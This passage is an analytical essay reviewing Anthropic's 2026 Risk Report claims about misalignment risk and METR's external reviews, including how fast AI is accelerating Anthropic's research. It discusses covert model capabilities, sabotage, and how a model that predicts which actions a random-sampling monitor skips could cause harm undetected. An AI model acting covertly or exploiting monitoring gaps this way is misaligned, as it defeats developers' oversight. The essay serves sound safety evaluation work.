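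Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August supports these estimates with eight claims.

| Claim, in Anthropic's words or close to them | What it is for |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Lets Anthropic treat a lack of visible misbehavior as evidence |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Listed pathways |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Listed pathways |
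| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Listed pathways |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or unknown context-dependent misalignment | Listed pathways |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Listed pathways |
| 7. Threat modeling is sufficient | Any other pathway |
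| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Engineered misalignment |

This argument is clearer than the one in February. The formula has a term for unlisted pathways, and one of the numbered claims is that this term is small.

The eight claims are not independent, and Anthropic acknowledges that if Claim 1 is false, many of the others fail too. If a model can act against its developer without leaving traces, tests and logs that show no problems are weak evidence of safety. Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now. He is more doubtful about Claim 6, because if pervasive misalignment has gone unnoticed, nobody has done much to mitigate it.

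Claim 5 relies partly on Anthropic's argument that a model would need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, and that monitors would catch at least one. One of Anthropic's monitors examines a random quarter of certain actions by coding agents. If a monitor examined a random quarter of all a model's actions and recognized every harmful one it examined, its chance of catching at least one of ten harmful attempts would be 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. But if the model could tell which actions would go unexamined and used only those to cause harm, the monitor would never catch it. Anthropic concedes that a model with enough situational awareness could in principle predict some of the gaps in its monitoring. When Anthropic asked its models to guess the most important weaknesses, they did not name the ones it was worried about.

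### "Threat modeling is sufficient"

Claim 7 is the completeness premise. Anthropic gives it about two pages, compared with about nine for Claim 1 and twelve for Claim 3. The main support for Claim 7 is that Anthropic thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, and that the eight pathways cover the possibilities it found.

Such a search is some evidence, but it would be stronger evidence if Anthropic could show that the search would probably have found any ninth pathway. For example, Anthropic could have a separate team draw up its own list and compare the two, as with the two reviewers of the air traffic and waste cases.

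Mowshowitz calls the threat modeling useful and necessary "but not sufficient" for the role Anthropic gives it. He compares the eight pathways to test questions that a student has seen beforehand. If a developer prepares specifically for eight dangers, success against them is poor evidence that it would handle an unexpected one. The list would be more informative if Anthropic had built its safeguards before receiving the pathways from somebody else.

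This is a good objection to treating the eight pathways as a sample of all dangers. It matters less for safeguards that don't depend on which pathway is involved, such as a monitor that flags any serious deception.

Mowshowitz also objects that the section covers only intentional harm and leaves out sloppy code and honest mistakes. The retailer's outage would fall outside it. He argues that OpenAI's July incident fits the eight pathways poorly because it was mostly incidental harm by agents pursuing other goals, including damage to the training process. Anthropic could reply that the pathways only have to cover catastrophes, and that the incident wasn't one. But an incident can reveal a type of pathway before anyone has seen it cause a catastrophe.

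Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Raising the rating was a sensible way to allow for faults in those arguments, but without definitions of "low" and "very low", readers can't tell how large the allowance is.

METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on October 20. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers with only the report can judge whether the eight claims support the conclusion, but they can't check the test results or look for logs that Anthropic overlooked.

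### How much faster Anthropic's research became

METR had much more access for its work on automated research. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined internal data at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

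Their main public evidence is an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports how the estimate depends on the method.

| Method | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the same kind of data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
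| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The estimate also depends on which models outsiders can see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher who doubts the value of safety cases, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

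METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. He also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. AP (2026) left out this qualification when it summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

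### Whether Anthropic had met its threshold

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's current policy uses it as a threshold. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. Anthropic regards this as an early warning. It worries most about a runaway process that multiplies the effective computing power behind its models by between a thousand and ten billion within a year.

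In the public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version included a reason to doubt this claim that readers of the public report could not see. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

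On November 5, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. METR also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, thought they had crossed it.

The threshold's wording can be read in more than one way. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace to only about 1.7 times, which falls short on a strict reading. On Cotra's reading, total progress has to double and AI has to be a plausible cause, so METR's overall estimate is enough. The 95% interval also extends well below two, so the index alone can't show whether the threshold has been met.

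In a securities filing at the start of November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, the company said it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

### Whether the February objection was borne out

METR objected in April that AI could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it, and by the autumn this had apparently happened. In its August report, Anthropic included a test of whether models can find the causes of problems its researchers had already solved. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8%, and Anthropic thought a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Full automation was therefore still some way off, but METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI.

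Cotra calculated how much help this would take. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so doubling the overall pace through software alone means improving algorithms perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test ideas, so in her simple model their work must speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. Because good ideas also become harder to find, she guesses the speedup would have to be about ten times. Her colleague Kwa (2026) calculated from figures on how much code Anthropic produces that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, although others at METR disagree. His estimate is compatible with hers because, by her reasoning, doubling researchers' output would be far from enough to double the pace of progress.

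The objection also held that such acceleration could be dangerous. That claim remains untested. No catastrophe has followed, and METR judged that the July models posed little catastrophic risk. Cotra thinks the speed-up could compound very rapidly. If it does, full automation would be a late point to start worrying.

The doubling also doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong about Opus 4.6, because stronger models came later and METR thinks other factors contributed to the early part of the acceleration. But the form of the argument was flawed. Anyone who had reused it in October would still have called the risk low, no matter how fast progress had become, because the models still could not do all of the research.

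Anthropic found some new support for the assumption that AI research comes first when it looked into several other fields for the August report. One interviewee estimated that AI had sped up robotics research by 10%, and people in biotechnology reported little effect so far because physical experiments take time. METR had asked for roughly this comparison, though a single interview is weak evidence about a whole field.

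### What METR saw and what readers can check

METR's access and its freedom to publish have varied a great deal.

| Review | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | Unredacted report and internal review, test data, interviews | METR could not publish the checklist answers |
| Automated research, April 2026 | Survey questions, internal review, some monitoring results | Could redact or veto, and did neither |
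| Misalignment, October 2026 | Only the internal version of the report | Could redact or veto, and did neither |
| Automated research, November 2026 | Private report, internal data, about fifteen interviews | Could redact non-public information, and redacted much of it |

METR (2026) also reviewed a separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 in March, again from an unredacted copy.

A veto can influence what reviewers write even if it is never used, and METR has said it wants to move to terms without one. METR took no payment for the November work, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can request an outside review of a risk report but had not requested one for the August report.

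METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the deepest review and also the hardest for readers to check. METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its reviewers found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible, since publishing the methods could speed up the race that the report warns about. METR was free to share its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause of the acceleration, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

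Readers could check METR's April objections by reading Anthropic's sentence and seeing that the two conditions were missing, but they can't check the 80% estimate that way. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena the full report.
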